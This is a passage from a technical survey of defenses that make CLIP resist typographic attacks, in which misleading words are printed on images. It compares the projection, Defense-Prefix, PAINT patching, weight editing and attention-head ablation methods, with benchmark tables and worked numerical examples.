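In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) tested the released ViT-B/32 matrix on many more datasets, applying it to both image and text embeddings. For the printed attacks, they added the name of a wrong class to images from ten standard datasets.

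| Test | Undefended | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 62.02% | 54.38% |
| Clean images, average of ten datasets | 61.55% | 49.50% |
| Printed attacks on ImageNet | 39.10% | 44.91% |
| Printed attacks, average of ten datasets | 34.59% | 37.44% |
| Handwritten, Disentangling | 43.27% | 77.78% |
| Handwritten, PAINT | 50.00% | 55.45% |
| Handwritten, RTA-100 | 47.20% | 57.60% |

The ImageNet results roughly agree with the original ones, and the gain on the Disentangling photographs was again large. The projection helped much less on the other datasets. Its gain on PAINT was six photographs out of 110. Azuma and Matsui's average for handwritten attacks rose from 46.82% to 63.61%, but it gives the small Disentangling set as much weight as RTA-100. Pooling all the photographs gives a rise from about 47% to 60%.

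Part of the difference probably comes from the photographs, since Azuma and Matsui's own defense also gained far more on Disentangling than on the other two sets. Disentangling has far fewer candidate labels, so the model has fewer wrong ones to choose from once the written word loses its influence.

The loss of clean accuracy also varied widely between datasets. *CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the results for each one. Its figures for the projection are identical to Azuma and Matsui's averages and individual scores, so they are probably reprinted rather than independently replicated. Clean accuracy fell from 84.13% to 55.01% on Food101 and from 58.71% to 40.33% on Stanford Cars. On both of these datasets, and on one of aircraft, the projection also lowered accuracy on images that carried a misleading word. Accuracy on attacked Food101 photographs fell from 57.20%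 to 43.41%.

Training the matrix on ImageNet photographs may explain the pattern. The directions that separate one dish or car model from another are of little use for most ImageNet classes, so losing them would have increased the training loss very little. Based on the averages over ten datasets, the projection would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 81% of the images contained a misleading printed word.

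Scores without a defense on the Disentangling photographs also differ between papers. They are 49.4% in the original paper, 43.27% in Azuma and Matsui's test, 45.56% in Wang and colleagues', and 54% in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025). Differences in prompts, candidate labels, image counts or models may explain this. Gains measured within one paper are therefore safer to compare than final scores from different papers.

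### Limits of working at the output

The projection takes little compute to use. Users can update stored image features with one matrix multiplication per vector, without running the encoder again, though Azuma and Matsui consider the need for this update a drawback. However, the matrix works only with the encoder that produced its training embeddings. Azuma and Matsui note that they couldn't apply it directly to RegionCLIP, an object detector with a fine-tuned CLIP encoder.

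The projection also leaves the encoder's internals unchanged, so a system that takes patch tokens from inside the encoder would bypass it. Liu and colleagues point out that the work on the projection showed that visual and lexical processing are separable but did not locate the units responsible.

Another weakness is that the matrix drops the same 256 dimensions from every image, whether or not the image contains writing. MirrorCLIP, a method by Wang and colleagues, chooses the dimensions separately for each image. Flipping an image usually makes words unreadable but leaves objects recognizable, so MirrorCLIP embeds both the image and its mirror image and treats a coordinate as textual if its sign differs between the two. On ten datasets, the average cosine between the two embeddings was 0.985 for clean images and 0.823 for images with added text.

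Setting those coordinates to zero raised average object accuracy over 13 attack datasets from 37.56% to 45.97%, while the fixed projection averages about 43.5%. Zeroing also left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 61.69% compared with 61.59% without it, whereas the projection lowered it by 12 points. This suggests that much of the projection's loss of clean accuracy comes from applying the same projection to every image, rather than from editing the final embedding.

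The full MirrorCLIP method adds the embedding of the flipped picture to what remains of the original one, and reached 54.38% on the attack datasets. Much of that extra gain comes from the encoder seeing unreadable text in the first place, since the flipped picture's embedding alone scored 55.97%. The full method keeps part of the original embedding because an attacker could write the word backwards. It needs a second run of the encoder, and it struggles with words such as "mom" that look almost the same in a mirror. On the Disentangling photographs the older projection still did slightly better, with 77.78% against 73.89%. (Wang and colleagues' table appears to swap their own scores for Disentangling and PAINT: 67.27% is a possible score on 110 images but not on 180.)

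### Later ways to separate words from objects

If the defender already knows the misleading word, a formula can remove it without contrastive training. Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia (2024), in *Scendi Score*, computed

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u-\Gamma v,\qquad \Gamma=C_{IT}C_{TT}^{-1}$$

Here $u$ is the image embedding and $v$ is the embedding of a description such as "text reading 'cassette player' on top of image". Over a set of captioned images, $C_{IT}$ measures how image coordinates vary with text coordinates, and $C_{TT}$ measures how text coordinates vary with each other. The matrix $\Gamma$ gives the best linear prediction of an image embedding from its caption, so the formula subtracts the part of $u$ predictable from the description.

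Ospanov and colleagues tested it on pictures from ten ImageNet classes with misleading class names printed on them. For pictures with "cassette player" printed on them, subtracting $v$ directly, without $\Gamma$, removed the bias toward that label but pushed many predictions to "french horn". With $\Gamma$, the predictions matched the pictured objects much better. A defender would first need a text detector to find the word. The test is also too small to predict performance on a thousand classes.

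In *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization*, Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024) train on attacked images, with the true object as the preferred label and the written word as the rejected one. Training moves the image embedding along the difference between the two label embeddings, while a penalty on clean images limits changes elsewhere. They also propose a learned linear map with adjustable singular values, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its main directions. Unlike an orthogonal projection, which either keeps or drops a direction, this map can reduce a concept's influence by degrees.

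*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a vision encoder that takes an instruction from the user and can embed either the written text or the object in the same image. In tests on ImageNet pictures with the name of another category printed on them, instructions could switch the embedding between the two, and an instruction to ignore text made the model more robust to typographic attacks. One encoder can therefore perform the two functions that Materzyńska and colleagues split between separate matrices, but it must be trained to accept instructions.

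## Can one learned word in the prompt make CLIP ignore written text?

One learned word in the prompt can make CLIP's labels considerably more resistant to written text with little loss of clean accuracy, but the image encoder still encodes that text exactly as before. Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui presented at a computer-vision workshop in 2023, inserts an artificial word, [DP], before the class name, so "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". Both encoders stay frozen, so the defense changes the class vectors (the text embeddings of the labels) but not the image embedding.

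### A word with no spelling

CLIP's text encoder first looks up each word of the prompt in a table of learned vectors, then passes the sequence through a transformer. [DP] is one extra vector at the lookup stage (512 numbers for ViT-B/32), and training changes only that vector.

The idea comes from image generation, where researchers had learned a made-up word for one subject, such as someone's dog, and then requested pictures of "a [V] dog" in new settings. Earlier work on CLIP prompts had learned all the words around the class name, which ties the prompt to one task. Azuma and Matsui kept the ordinary prompt sentence and learned a single word that users can put before any class name.

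### Two losses

Let $u$ be the embedding of a clean photograph and $\bar u$ the embedding of the same photograph with a wrong class name pasted on it. Each class $k$ has an ordinary vector $v_k$ and a vector $v_k^{DP}$ from the prompt with the prefix. Write $p_k(u,v)$ for the usual zero-shot probability of class $k$, and $y$ for the true class. The defense loss is

$$L_{\text{defense}} = -\log p_y(\bar u, v^{DP})$$

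It is small when the attacked photograph gets a high probability for the object it shows. The identity loss compares predictions on the clean photograph with and without the prefix:

$$L_{\text{identity}} = \sum_k p_k(u,v)\,\log\frac{p_k(u,v)}{p_k(u,v^{DP})}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals zero when the prefix leaves every probability unchanged. Training minimizes

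$$L = L_{\text{defense}} + 3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The identity loss doesn't use the true label. It holds the prefix to CLIP's original predictions, including the mistaken ones.

### One training step

The training images come from ImageNet-100. Azuma and Matsui pasted a wrong class name at a random position on each one, in one of three fonts and eight colors. A step then runs as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of 512 photographs with their attacked copies. One might show a dog, with "bird" pasted on the copy.
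2. It picks one of 81 sentence templates at random, such as "a sculpture of a {class}", and fills in all 100 class names, once with [DP] and once without. The text encoder turns these into 200 class vectors.
3. The image encoder embeds both versions of each photograph.
4. The program compares the attacked dog with the 100 prefixed vectors to get the defense loss, and the clean dog with both sets of vectors to get the identity loss.
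5. It calculates how the total loss would respond to a small change in each number of the [DP] vector, and shifts the vector slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

To see the effect of the weight of 3, suppose that dog and bird are the only classes, and take some invented probabilities for dog. With the learned prefix, the attacked photograph gets 30% and the clean one gets 80%, compared with 90% for the clean one with the ordinary prompt. The defense loss is 1.20 and the identity loss is 0.04, for a weighted total of 1.31. A different prefix might raise the attacked photograph to 60% but lower the clean one to 50%. Its total would be 0.51 + 3 × 0.37 = 1.62, so training would favor the first prefix. With equal weights, the second prefix would have the lower total, 0.88 compared with 1.24.

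Azuma and Matsui started from a random vector and trained for ten passes over the data on one V100 graphics card.

### Why moving the labels can change the answer

The three-coordinate example of the apple with the "iPod" note also applies here. The first coordinate is high for apples, the second for music players and the third for the written word "iPod". This time the image keeps all three coordinates, and the learned word changes the coordinates of the label "iPod".

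| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with [DP] |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) |
| Label "Granny Smith" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Label "iPod" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.96, 0.28) |
| Cosine of image and "Granny Smith" | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cosine of image and "iPod" | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The image's third coordinate still encodes the note, but the new label has little weight on that coordinate. A photograph of a real iPod, at (0, 1, 0), would score 0.96 with the new label, compared with 0.6 with the old one.

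The prefix has to move different class vectors in different directions. If it added the same vector to all of them, every score for an image would rise or fall by the same amount (apart from a small effect of rescaling the vectors to length one), and the ranking would stay the same. One learned word can affect each class differently because the transformer combines it with the class name that follows.

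The position of the prefix matters, which fits this account. Object accuracy on printed attacks was 44.13% with the prefix at the start of the sentence, 44.20% with it directly before the class name, and 37.82% with it at the end. Accuracy is probably lower at the end because each token in CLIP's text encoder can draw only on earlier ones, so a prefix there can't affect how the encoder processes the class name.

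Azuma and Matsui also used prefixed prompts to guide the image generator VQGAN. For "peas", "corn" and "flower", ordinary prompts again produced images of the written words, while prefixed prompts produced recognizable subjects along with strings of nonsense letters. The prefix seems to remove most of a label's match to its particular spelling, but some match to writing in general remains.

Like the projection, the prefix can't undo a shift in the object coordinates themselves.

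### What an unchanged image embedding means in practice

A company with millions of stored image embeddings can adopt the prefix without recomputing them, because only the labels need to be embedded again. It can also include [DP] when searching for objects and omit it when searching for text, since reading accuracy with ordinary prompts is unaffected. Reading accuracy presumably falls with the prefix, but Azuma and Matsui did not measure it.

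The defense protects only comparisons with prefixed labels. A prefix would not stop the attacks in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which fooled classifiers trained directly on image features. It also would not protect a search for images similar to a given image.

The same goes for large vision-language models that discard CLIP's text encoder. A chatbot such as LLaVA passes the image encoder's patch tokens to a language model, which has no class vectors to move. Putting the [DP] vector into the chatbot's own prompt wouldn't help, because the vector was trained to work with CLIP's text encoder and the language model uses different word vectors. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) describes the method as dependent on a CLIP-style list of class names and omits it from tests on open-ended questions about text in images.

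### Results on ten datasets

Azuma and Matsui trained the prefix on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it with ViT-B/32 on the same ten datasets and printed attacks used to test the projection. Most of the classes in these datasets were not in the training set. The table gives object accuracy without and with the prefix.

| Dataset | Clean images | Printed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.02% → 62.48% | 39.10% → 49.83% |
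| Caltech101 (objects) | 88.64% → 89.28% | 63.97% → 79.54% |
| OxfordPets | 87.35% → 87.22% | 58.95% → 72.88% |
| StanfordCars | 58.72% → 57.47% | 21.02% → 28.64% |
| Flowers102 | 66.32% → 63.82% | 31.32% → 44.12% |
| Food101 | 84.14% → 83.65% | 56.27% → 67.79% |
| FGVCAircraft | 18.99% → 19.26% | 10.83% → 14.49% |
| DTD (textures) | 44.57% → 40.64% | 25.53% → 31.60% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 61.74% → 61.41% | 34.02% → 43.50% |
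| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.98% → 43.85% | 4.86% → 9.65% |
| Average | 61.55% → 60.91% | 34.59% → 44.20% |

The prefix raised accuracy on attacked images on all ten datasets, so it transfers to new classes, but it is only a partial defense. Printed words had lowered the undefended model's accuracy by 27 points on average, and the prefix recovered 9.6 of those points, or 36%. The share recovered ranged from 63% on Caltech101, which like ImageNet consists largely of objects and animals, to 13% on EuroSAT. Even with the prefix, the model did no better than random guessing among EuroSAT's ten classes.

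The prefix's main advantage over the projection is that it loses little accuracy on clean images. Based on these averages, the prefix raises overall accuracy once about 6% of the images carry a misleading printed word, compared with about 81% for the projection. The largest loss was 3.9 points, on textures. The training classes were all nouns, so the prefix may not combine well with adjectives such as "striped", which name the texture classes.

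Hufe and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a prefix for a ViT-L model. Clean accuracy rose 1.9 points on ImageNet-100, which supplied the training images, and fell 3.4 points on aircraft. They suspect the training also picks up features that help specifically with the ImageNet-100 classes.

On photographs of real notes, accuracy rose from 43.27% to 71.93% on Disentangling, from 50.00% to 63.64% on PAINT and from 47.20% to 58.00% on RTA-100, which Azuma and Matsui created for this study. Their reported average across the three datasets rose from 46.82% to 64.52%. If each photograph is weighted equally instead, accuracy rose from about 47% to 60%, the same as with the projection. The prefix was trained only on printed words, so these gains show that it also works on handwriting.

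These scores measure object accuracy, not how often the model still chose the written word. Lu and colleagues examined the attack's effect more directly by testing the prefix with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on 8,558 attacked images from three newer collections. The prefix corrected 39.3% of the errors the attacks had caused and introduced errors in 3.2% of the answers that had been right despite the attacks.

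### Which parts of the recipe matter

The identity loss is important for clean accuracy. Without it, accuracy was lower on every dataset, and the average over the ten fell to 55.43%. Its exact weight matters little, since scores varied by one or two points with no trend when Azuma and Matsui tried values from 2 to 4.

A prefix trained with the identity loss alone scored 35.19% on printed attacks, about the same as no defense. Although it had never been trained on an attacked image, it averaged 51.16% on the photographs of real notes, 4.3 points above undefended CLIP. Some of the 17.7-point gain on real notes may therefore come from chance or from simply having an extra word in the prompt, rather than from learning to resist text.

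Prefixes longer than one word did worse. Two learned words lowered clean accuracy to 59.57%, and three lowered it to 47.30%, with accuracy on printed attacks back down to 34.23%. Three words can in principle do anything that one can, so the drop is probably because longer prefixes are harder to train.

### Object detection

The prefix changes only the text prompt, so it can also work with a retrained image encoder. Azuma and Matsui tested this on the detector RegionCLIP, which compares the embedding of each image region with the embeddings of category names. They learned a second prefix with the CLIP model RN50x4, using only classification images, and inserted it into the detector's category names without further training.

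The attack consisted of text printed inside the box around each object. The table shows average precision, a standard detection score from 0 to 100, on two collections of photographs, COCO and LVIS. The COCO scores count a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. LVIS has many more categories, and its scores are averaged over that overlap requirement and stricter ones.

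| | Clean, no prefix | Attacked, no prefix | Attacked, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, true boxes supplied | 65.5 | 25.0 | 41.0 |
| LVIS, true boxes supplied | 50.2 | 31.9 | 38.1 |
| COCO, boxes found by the detector | 29.6 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| LVIS, boxes found by the detector | 11.1 | 5.17 | 6.25 |

The 16-point gain on COCO depends on giving the detector the true box for every object. When the detector had to find the objects itself, as it would in use, the prefix recovered only about 18% of the points lost to the attack, compared with 40% on COCO and 34% on LVIS with the true boxes. On clean images, the prefix changed the scores by at most 0.3 points.

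### Training cost and larger encoders

Using the prefix adds almost no computation when the model runs, but learning it takes hours. On one H200, a high-end data-center card, Hufe and colleagues needed about 4 hours for ViT-B, 6.4 for ViT-L and 11 for ViT-H. They also report that training ran out of memory for models larger than ViT-L. That limit evidently applies to the 24-gigabyte Titan RTX they were discussing, since they list a ViT-H training time for the H200.

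*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives results for ViT-H/14 and two larger encoders, g/14 and bigG/14. A later paper by Liu and colleagues lists gradient calculations through the whole image encoder among the method's computational requirements. The loss doesn't require them, because the image embeddings don't depend on the prefix, so the gradient has to pass only through the text encoder. A defender could compute the image embeddings once, store them, and then train without the image encoder.

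Encoder size had no consistent effect on how well the prefix worked. On Disentangling, the gain in object accuracy shrank from 32 points with ViT-B/16 to under 2 points with each of the two largest encoders. On PAINT it grew from 8 points to 19 with bigG/14, and on RTA-100 it stayed between about 7 and 10. The Disentangling gains use the earlier paper's undefended scores. The later paper pairs the same prefix scores with lower undefended scores, which makes the gains look larger, but its undefended percentages fit a set of 160 images and the prefix scores fit 180, so the earlier pairing is fairer. Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by only 0.14 points on average across the five encoders, but the prefix is normally trained on those classes, so this figure doesn't measure the loss in accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

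## What does patching the encoder's weights achieve?

Patching the encoder's weights can make CLIP much more resistant to typographic attacks while lowering clean accuracy by one or two points. The gain extends to objects that were absent from the patching data, though its size varies widely between tests. The best-known method is PAINT (patching with interpolation), which Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*. PAINT changes weights throughout the image encoder, which the projection and the prefix leave unchanged.

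### Fine-tuning, then averaging

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new examples. It can teach CLIP to ignore writing, but it often damages other abilities. PAINT limits the damage by moving the weights only part of the way to their fine-tuned values:

1. Choose a patching task, on which the model should improve, and a supported task, on which it should stay as good as it was. Against typographic attacks, the patching task is to label photographs that carry a wrong class name, and the supported task is ImageNet.
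2. Start from CLIP's original weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tune the image encoder on the patching task. Call the result $\theta_1$. The text encoder stays frozen, so the model still accepts any list of class names.
3. Average the two sets of weights, using a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1.
4. Try values of α from 0 to 1 on held-out images from both tasks, and keep the one with the highest average accuracy.

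The patched weights are

$$\theta_{\text{patch}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

A weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.60 becomes 0.34 at α = 0.35. Trying another α requires no further training, and the patched encoder is a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original.

Ilharco and colleagues showed this with a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At an α of about 0.25, the model gained around 50 percentage points on MNIST and lost a negligible amount on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Across nine tasks on which CLIP did poorly, patching raised accuracy by 15 to 60 points and kept ImageNet accuracy within one point of the original.

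### Why a point in between can keep both abilities

This invented example has four attacked photographs (A to D) and four clean ones (E to H). A photograph's margin is the score of its correct label minus the highest score of any wrong label, so the model is right when the margin is positive. We assume each margin changes linearly from its original value to its fine-tuned value as α rises.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
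|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (attacked) | −1 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 9 |
| B (attacked) | −2 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 8 |
| C (attacked) | −3 | −0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 7 |
| D (attacked) | −6 | −3.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| E (clean) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| F (clean) | 8 | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| G (clean) | 6 | 3.25 | 0.5 | −2.25 | −5 |
| H (clean) | 7 | 4.75 | 2.5 | 0.25 | −2 |
| **Accuracy, attacked** | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
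| **Accuracy, clean** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |

Halfway between the two models, accuracy is 75% on the attacked photographs and 100% on the clean ones. Linear interpolation between the two models' accuracies would give only 50% and 75%. The midpoint does better because fine-tuning keeps raising the margin of A long after the label is right, while the clean photographs start with enough margin to lose some and still be classified correctly. The average accuracy is the same at α = 0.5 and α = 0.75, but 0.5 is better for a user who expects few attacks.

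The outputs of a real network don't follow straight lines in its weights, but they can come close when the two models share a starting point. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, build on an earlier finding called cross-task linearity. If two models were fine-tuned from the same original, then averaging their weights gives nearly the same features as averaging their features:

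$$f(x;\,\alpha\theta_i+(1-\alpha)\theta_j)\approx \alpha f(x;\theta_i)+(1-\alpha)f(x;\theta_j)$$

Kim and Do argue that the match is even closer between the original model and its own fine-tuned version, because their weights are closer to each other. When they gradually moved ViT-B/32's features for a class from the original to the fine-tuned values, accuracy on that class rose smoothly across six tasks, fastest at the beginning.

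Averaging the weights of models with different starting points usually fails. A unit that detects letters in one network may detect fur in the other, and the averaged unit may detect neither.

Even with a shared starting point, there may be no good value of α. If photograph G in the table had started with a margin of 1 instead of 6, the model would have begun to misclassify it at α = 0.17, before it got B or C right. *Tug-of-War No More* (2026) describes this problem for adversarial attacks in general. Simply merging weight changes gave a nearly linear trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The paper attributes this to treating all weights equally, including those on which the two goals conflict. PAINT also applies a single coefficient to all weights. According to *MERGETUNE* (2026), combining an original and a fine-tuned model often fails to fully reconcile what each has learned,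 and performance can be unstable.

Ilharco and colleagues found PAINT less effective on small models and ResNets. It also worked less well when they patched a model for several tasks one after another.

### Results on typographic attacks

For the typographic experiment, Ilharco and colleagues pasted wrong class names onto scene photographs from SUN397. They then tested the patched model on their 110 photographs of everyday objects with handwritten notes. Object accuracy rose by 41 percentage points, or about 45 photographs, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

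The training images showed printed words on scenes, while the test images showed handwriting beside objects from other classes, so the model can't have improved by memorizing the test classes or a particular font. It learned more generally to give writing less weight. The ImageNet score doesn't measure how much reading ability the model kept.

Azuma and Matsui found a much smaller benefit on real photographs when they ran PAINT on ViT-B/32 to compare it with their prefix. They fine-tuned the image encoder on attacked images from ImageNet-100 and set α to 0.35.

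| Test | Undefended | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 62.02% | 61.82% |
| Clean StanfordCars | 58.72% | 55.30% |
| Clean images, average of ten datasets | 61.55% | 59.63% |
| Printed attacks on ImageNet | 39.10% | 55.9% |
| Printed attacks on Caltech101 | 63.97% | 83.57% |
| Printed attacks on StanfordCars | 21.02% | 33.44% |
| Printed attacks, average of ten datasets | 34.59% | 49.93% |
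| Handwritten, Disentangling | 43.27% | 53.22% |
| Handwritten, PAINT | 50.00% | 58.18% |
| Handwritten, RTA-100 | 47.20% | 53.60% |

Patching recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to printed words, compared with 36% for the prefix. But it lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.9 points, compared with 0.6 for the prefix, and most of that 1.9-point loss came from datasets other than ImageNet. Based on these averages, patching raises overall accuracy once about 11% of the images carry a misleading printed word.

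The order was reversed on handwriting. Across the three sets of photographs combined, patching raised accuracy from about 47% to 54%, while the prefix reached 60%. Azuma and Matsui conclude that their prefix is more robust to changes in the appearance of text. One plausible reason is that during fine-tuning the image encoder can learn to recognize pasted letters and discount those in particular. A prefix changes only the labels, so it can treat printed and handwritten words differently only through differences already present in the image embedding.

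This weakness may not be inherent in PAINT. The original experiment also trained on printed words, yet it gained 41 points on the same 110 photographs, while the rerun gained 8. The two runs used different training images. Encoder size may also matter, because PAINT tends to work better on larger models and Azuma and Matsui tested only a ViT-B/32. They also used one fixed coefficient for all datasets. A larger coefficient might have improved resistance to handwriting but lowered clean accuracy further.

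### A change to the whole encoder

PAINT alters the weights in every layer, so it can change every token the encoder produces, including the patch tokens that some larger systems use. But the fine-tuning optimizes only the image embedding, which comes from the class token. The patch tokens change as a side effect, and they might still encode text in a form those systems can read.

Azuma and Matsui point out that after patching the encoder's weights, anyone with stored image embeddings must run the whole collection through the new encoder. They also couldn't apply PAINT directly to the detector RegionCLIP, just as they couldn't apply the projection directly.

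Patching the encoder by fine-tuning changes millions of weights at once, and the changes don't show which features the model stopped using. The model may have stopped copying letters into the class token, or it may still copy them and cancel their effect later. The difference matters if an attacker uses a style of writing that the training images didn't cover. The defense of Hufe and colleagues instead locates the components that make the model sensitive to text and then suppresses them, without fine-tuning or gradients.

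A method for inspecting weights might make a patch easier to interpret. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, analyze the matrix $W_{VO}$ that determines what an attention head extracts from a token and what it writes. They split it with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts:

$$W_{VO}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

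Each part reads information along one direction, $u_i$, and writes it along another, $v_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The group describes each direction with a few words or phrases whose CLIP embeddings add up to roughly that direction. In a ViT-L/14, the strongest part of one head matched phrases about red things, and the strongest part of another matched phrases about winter. The analysis requires no images. An editor can weaken a part by lowering its $\sigma_i$.

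Gentile and colleagues also found that fine-tuning mainly changes the strength of existing features and adds few entirely new ones. If that holds for typographic attacks, a PAINT patch may mostly weaken features that carry text. Comparing the decomposition before and after patching could test this.

### Smaller edits to the weights

Before PAINT, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, had already changed how a CLIP model responded to a word with a single example. They pasted "iPod" onto a photograph of a can opener, made a second copy with a white patch in place of the word, and edited one layer of a ResNet-50 so that the word would produce the same output as the blank patch. The edit has the form

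$$W' = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\top}$$

Here $d$ is the main direction of the layer's inputs at the positions where the word appears, and $C$ describes how the layer's other inputs vary. The procedure learns only the vector $\Lambda$. For an input $k$, the edit changes the output by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}d)\cdot k$. That number is large for the lettering and, ideally, close to zero for everything else, so the edit barely changes the layer's output for the rest of the image.

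The edit corrected every error that "iPod" notes had caused in a small set of photographs of household objects. A photograph of a teapot with a handwritten note worked equally well as the single example for the edit. Fine-tuning on the same example also corrected many of the errors, but it was sensitive to the training settings and did more damage elsewhere. Some fine-tuned models linked the text "iPod" to the class of the example photograph, and some became worse at recognizing real iPods. However, Santurkar and colleagues targeted only one word, and an attacker can choose another.

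Kim and Do also target a known attack, but they start from the shift it causes in the encoder's features. They average the features of attacked and clean photographs of an object separately, then subtract from each average the corresponding average from an untrained encoder. The difference between the two results estimates what the text adds. The defense subtracts 1.5 times this difference, either each time the model runs or permanently, by training a few layers to produce the corrected features. The table gives accuracy on a test with six ImageNet classes and 15 images per class.

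| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, original model | 75.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked images, original model | 48.9% | 76.7% | 38.9% |
| Attacked, correction at run time | 88.9% | 98.9% | 93.3% |
| Attacked, correction in the weights | 98.9% | 99.0% | 93.3% |
| Attacked, trained to match clean images directly | 97.7% | 91.1% | 87.8% |

These scores are much higher than PAINT's, but the test is far easier. It has only six classes, and the 15 images of each class are altered copies of web images, so some test images may closely resemble the four used for training. The edited ViT-B/16 also did better on attacked images than the original did on clean ones, so the edit must have improved recognition of the six classes as well as removing the effect of the text. The results don't show whether the correction would help with other objects, as PAINT did.

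*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) reports a stronger test of removing parts of the encoder. Its method, COAR-Edit, estimates how much each component contributes to a prediction, then selects components whose ablation corrects the errors caused by printed words while leaving predictions on clean images alone. On a ViT-B/16 and the 180 Disentangling images, printed words lowered accuracy from 95% to 51%, and real notes lowered it to 54%. Although the method chose the components using printed words, ablating them raised accuracy on held-out photographs of real notes to 86%, recovering about 78% of the loss. The method needs no fine-tuning and provides a list of the removed components.

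## What happens when the text-reading heads are switched off?

Switching off a small share of a CLIP encoder's attention heads recovers most of the accuracy lost to pasted words and lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 by less than one point. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first described this defense in *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, and published a revised version as Dyslexify at ICLR in 2026. While COAR-Edit chooses components by their estimated effect on the model's answers, Dyslexify ranks attention heads by how much of their attention falls on text, then switches off as many of the top-ranked heads as it can without lowering clean accuracy too much.

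### Scoring heads by where they attend

To rank the heads, Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs that originally had little text in them and pasted a word at the bottom center of each one. Because the word is always in the same place, they know in advance which patches contain it. For each head, they recorded the attention weights $a_t$ that the class token gives to the patches, and computed the Typographic Attention Score:

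$$T=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_t m_t\,a_t(x)}{\sum_t a_t(x)}$$

Here $D$ is the set of photographs, and $m_t$ is 1 if patch $t$ lies in the text region and 0 otherwise. Both inner sums run over the patches only, so they leave out the class token's attention to itself.

A head's score depends on how it divides its attention within the picture, but not on how much of its attention goes to the picture. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the class token, 0.3 to the patches with the word and 0.1 to the rest of the picture. Its score for that photograph is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. A head that gives 0.96 to the class token, 0.032 to the word and 0.008 to the rest scores higher, at 0.8, although it copies far less from the word.

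In the first version's measurements on ViT-B, a head that spread its attention evenly would have scored 0.214. The average over all 144 heads was 0.269, so most heads had no particular preference for the text region. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored about three times the average. Their location fits the earlier probe results, in which the word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after those layers.

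The fixed position makes the score easy to compute, but a head that favors the bottom of every picture, with or without text, would also score well. Attention weights also don't determine what a head copies. Liu and colleagues object that Dyslexify never checks what the attended patches encode, and that attention weights become a less reliable guide in deeper models. The ranking is therefore best treated as a list of heads that may read text.

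### Choosing which heads to switch off

The selection program tests the heads one at a time in ranked order. It switches off each head together with all those it has already accepted, then measures accuracy on clean images from ImageNet-100. If accuracy is less than one percentage point below the intact model's, the program adds the head to the list of heads to switch off, which Hufe and colleagues call the circuit. Otherwise it turns the head back on and skips it. The program can skip at most ten heads.

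Here is an invented example with four heads and an intact model that scores 80.0% on clean images.

| Head tried | Score | Heads off during the test | Clean accuracy | Total loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | A | 79.8% | 0.2 | Accept |
| B | 0.72 | A, B | 78.6% | 1.4 | Skip |
| C | 0.55 | A, C | 80.1% | −0.1 | Accept |
| D | 0.31 | A, C, D | 79.3% | 0.7 | Accept |

The final circuit consists of heads A, C and D. Head B might be important for reading text, but it evidently does something else the model needs to recognize objects. Head D scores barely above the average for ViT-B, so it may have little to do with text. The program accepts it anyway because it tests only whether clean accuracy holds up, not whether switching off a head weakens an attack.

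The order in which heads are switched off also matters, because the one-point tolerance covers the whole circuit. Switching off D used up most of what remained, so a fifth head that lowered accuracy by another 0.4 points would have to stay on, even if it carried more text than D.

The first version of the method stopped at the first head that broke the tolerance instead of skipping it. In the example, it would have switched off only A. Skipping lets the program continue past a head that mixes text with something useful.

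Hufe and colleagues ran the clean test on 5% of the ImageNet-100 training images, about 50 per class. One point of accuracy is about 50 of these 5,000 images, so a few images can decide whether a borderline head stays on. The tolerance also applies only to this sample. In the first version, ViT-G lost 1.06 points on the ImageNet-100 test, slightly more than the intended limit.

### Only the class token loses the information

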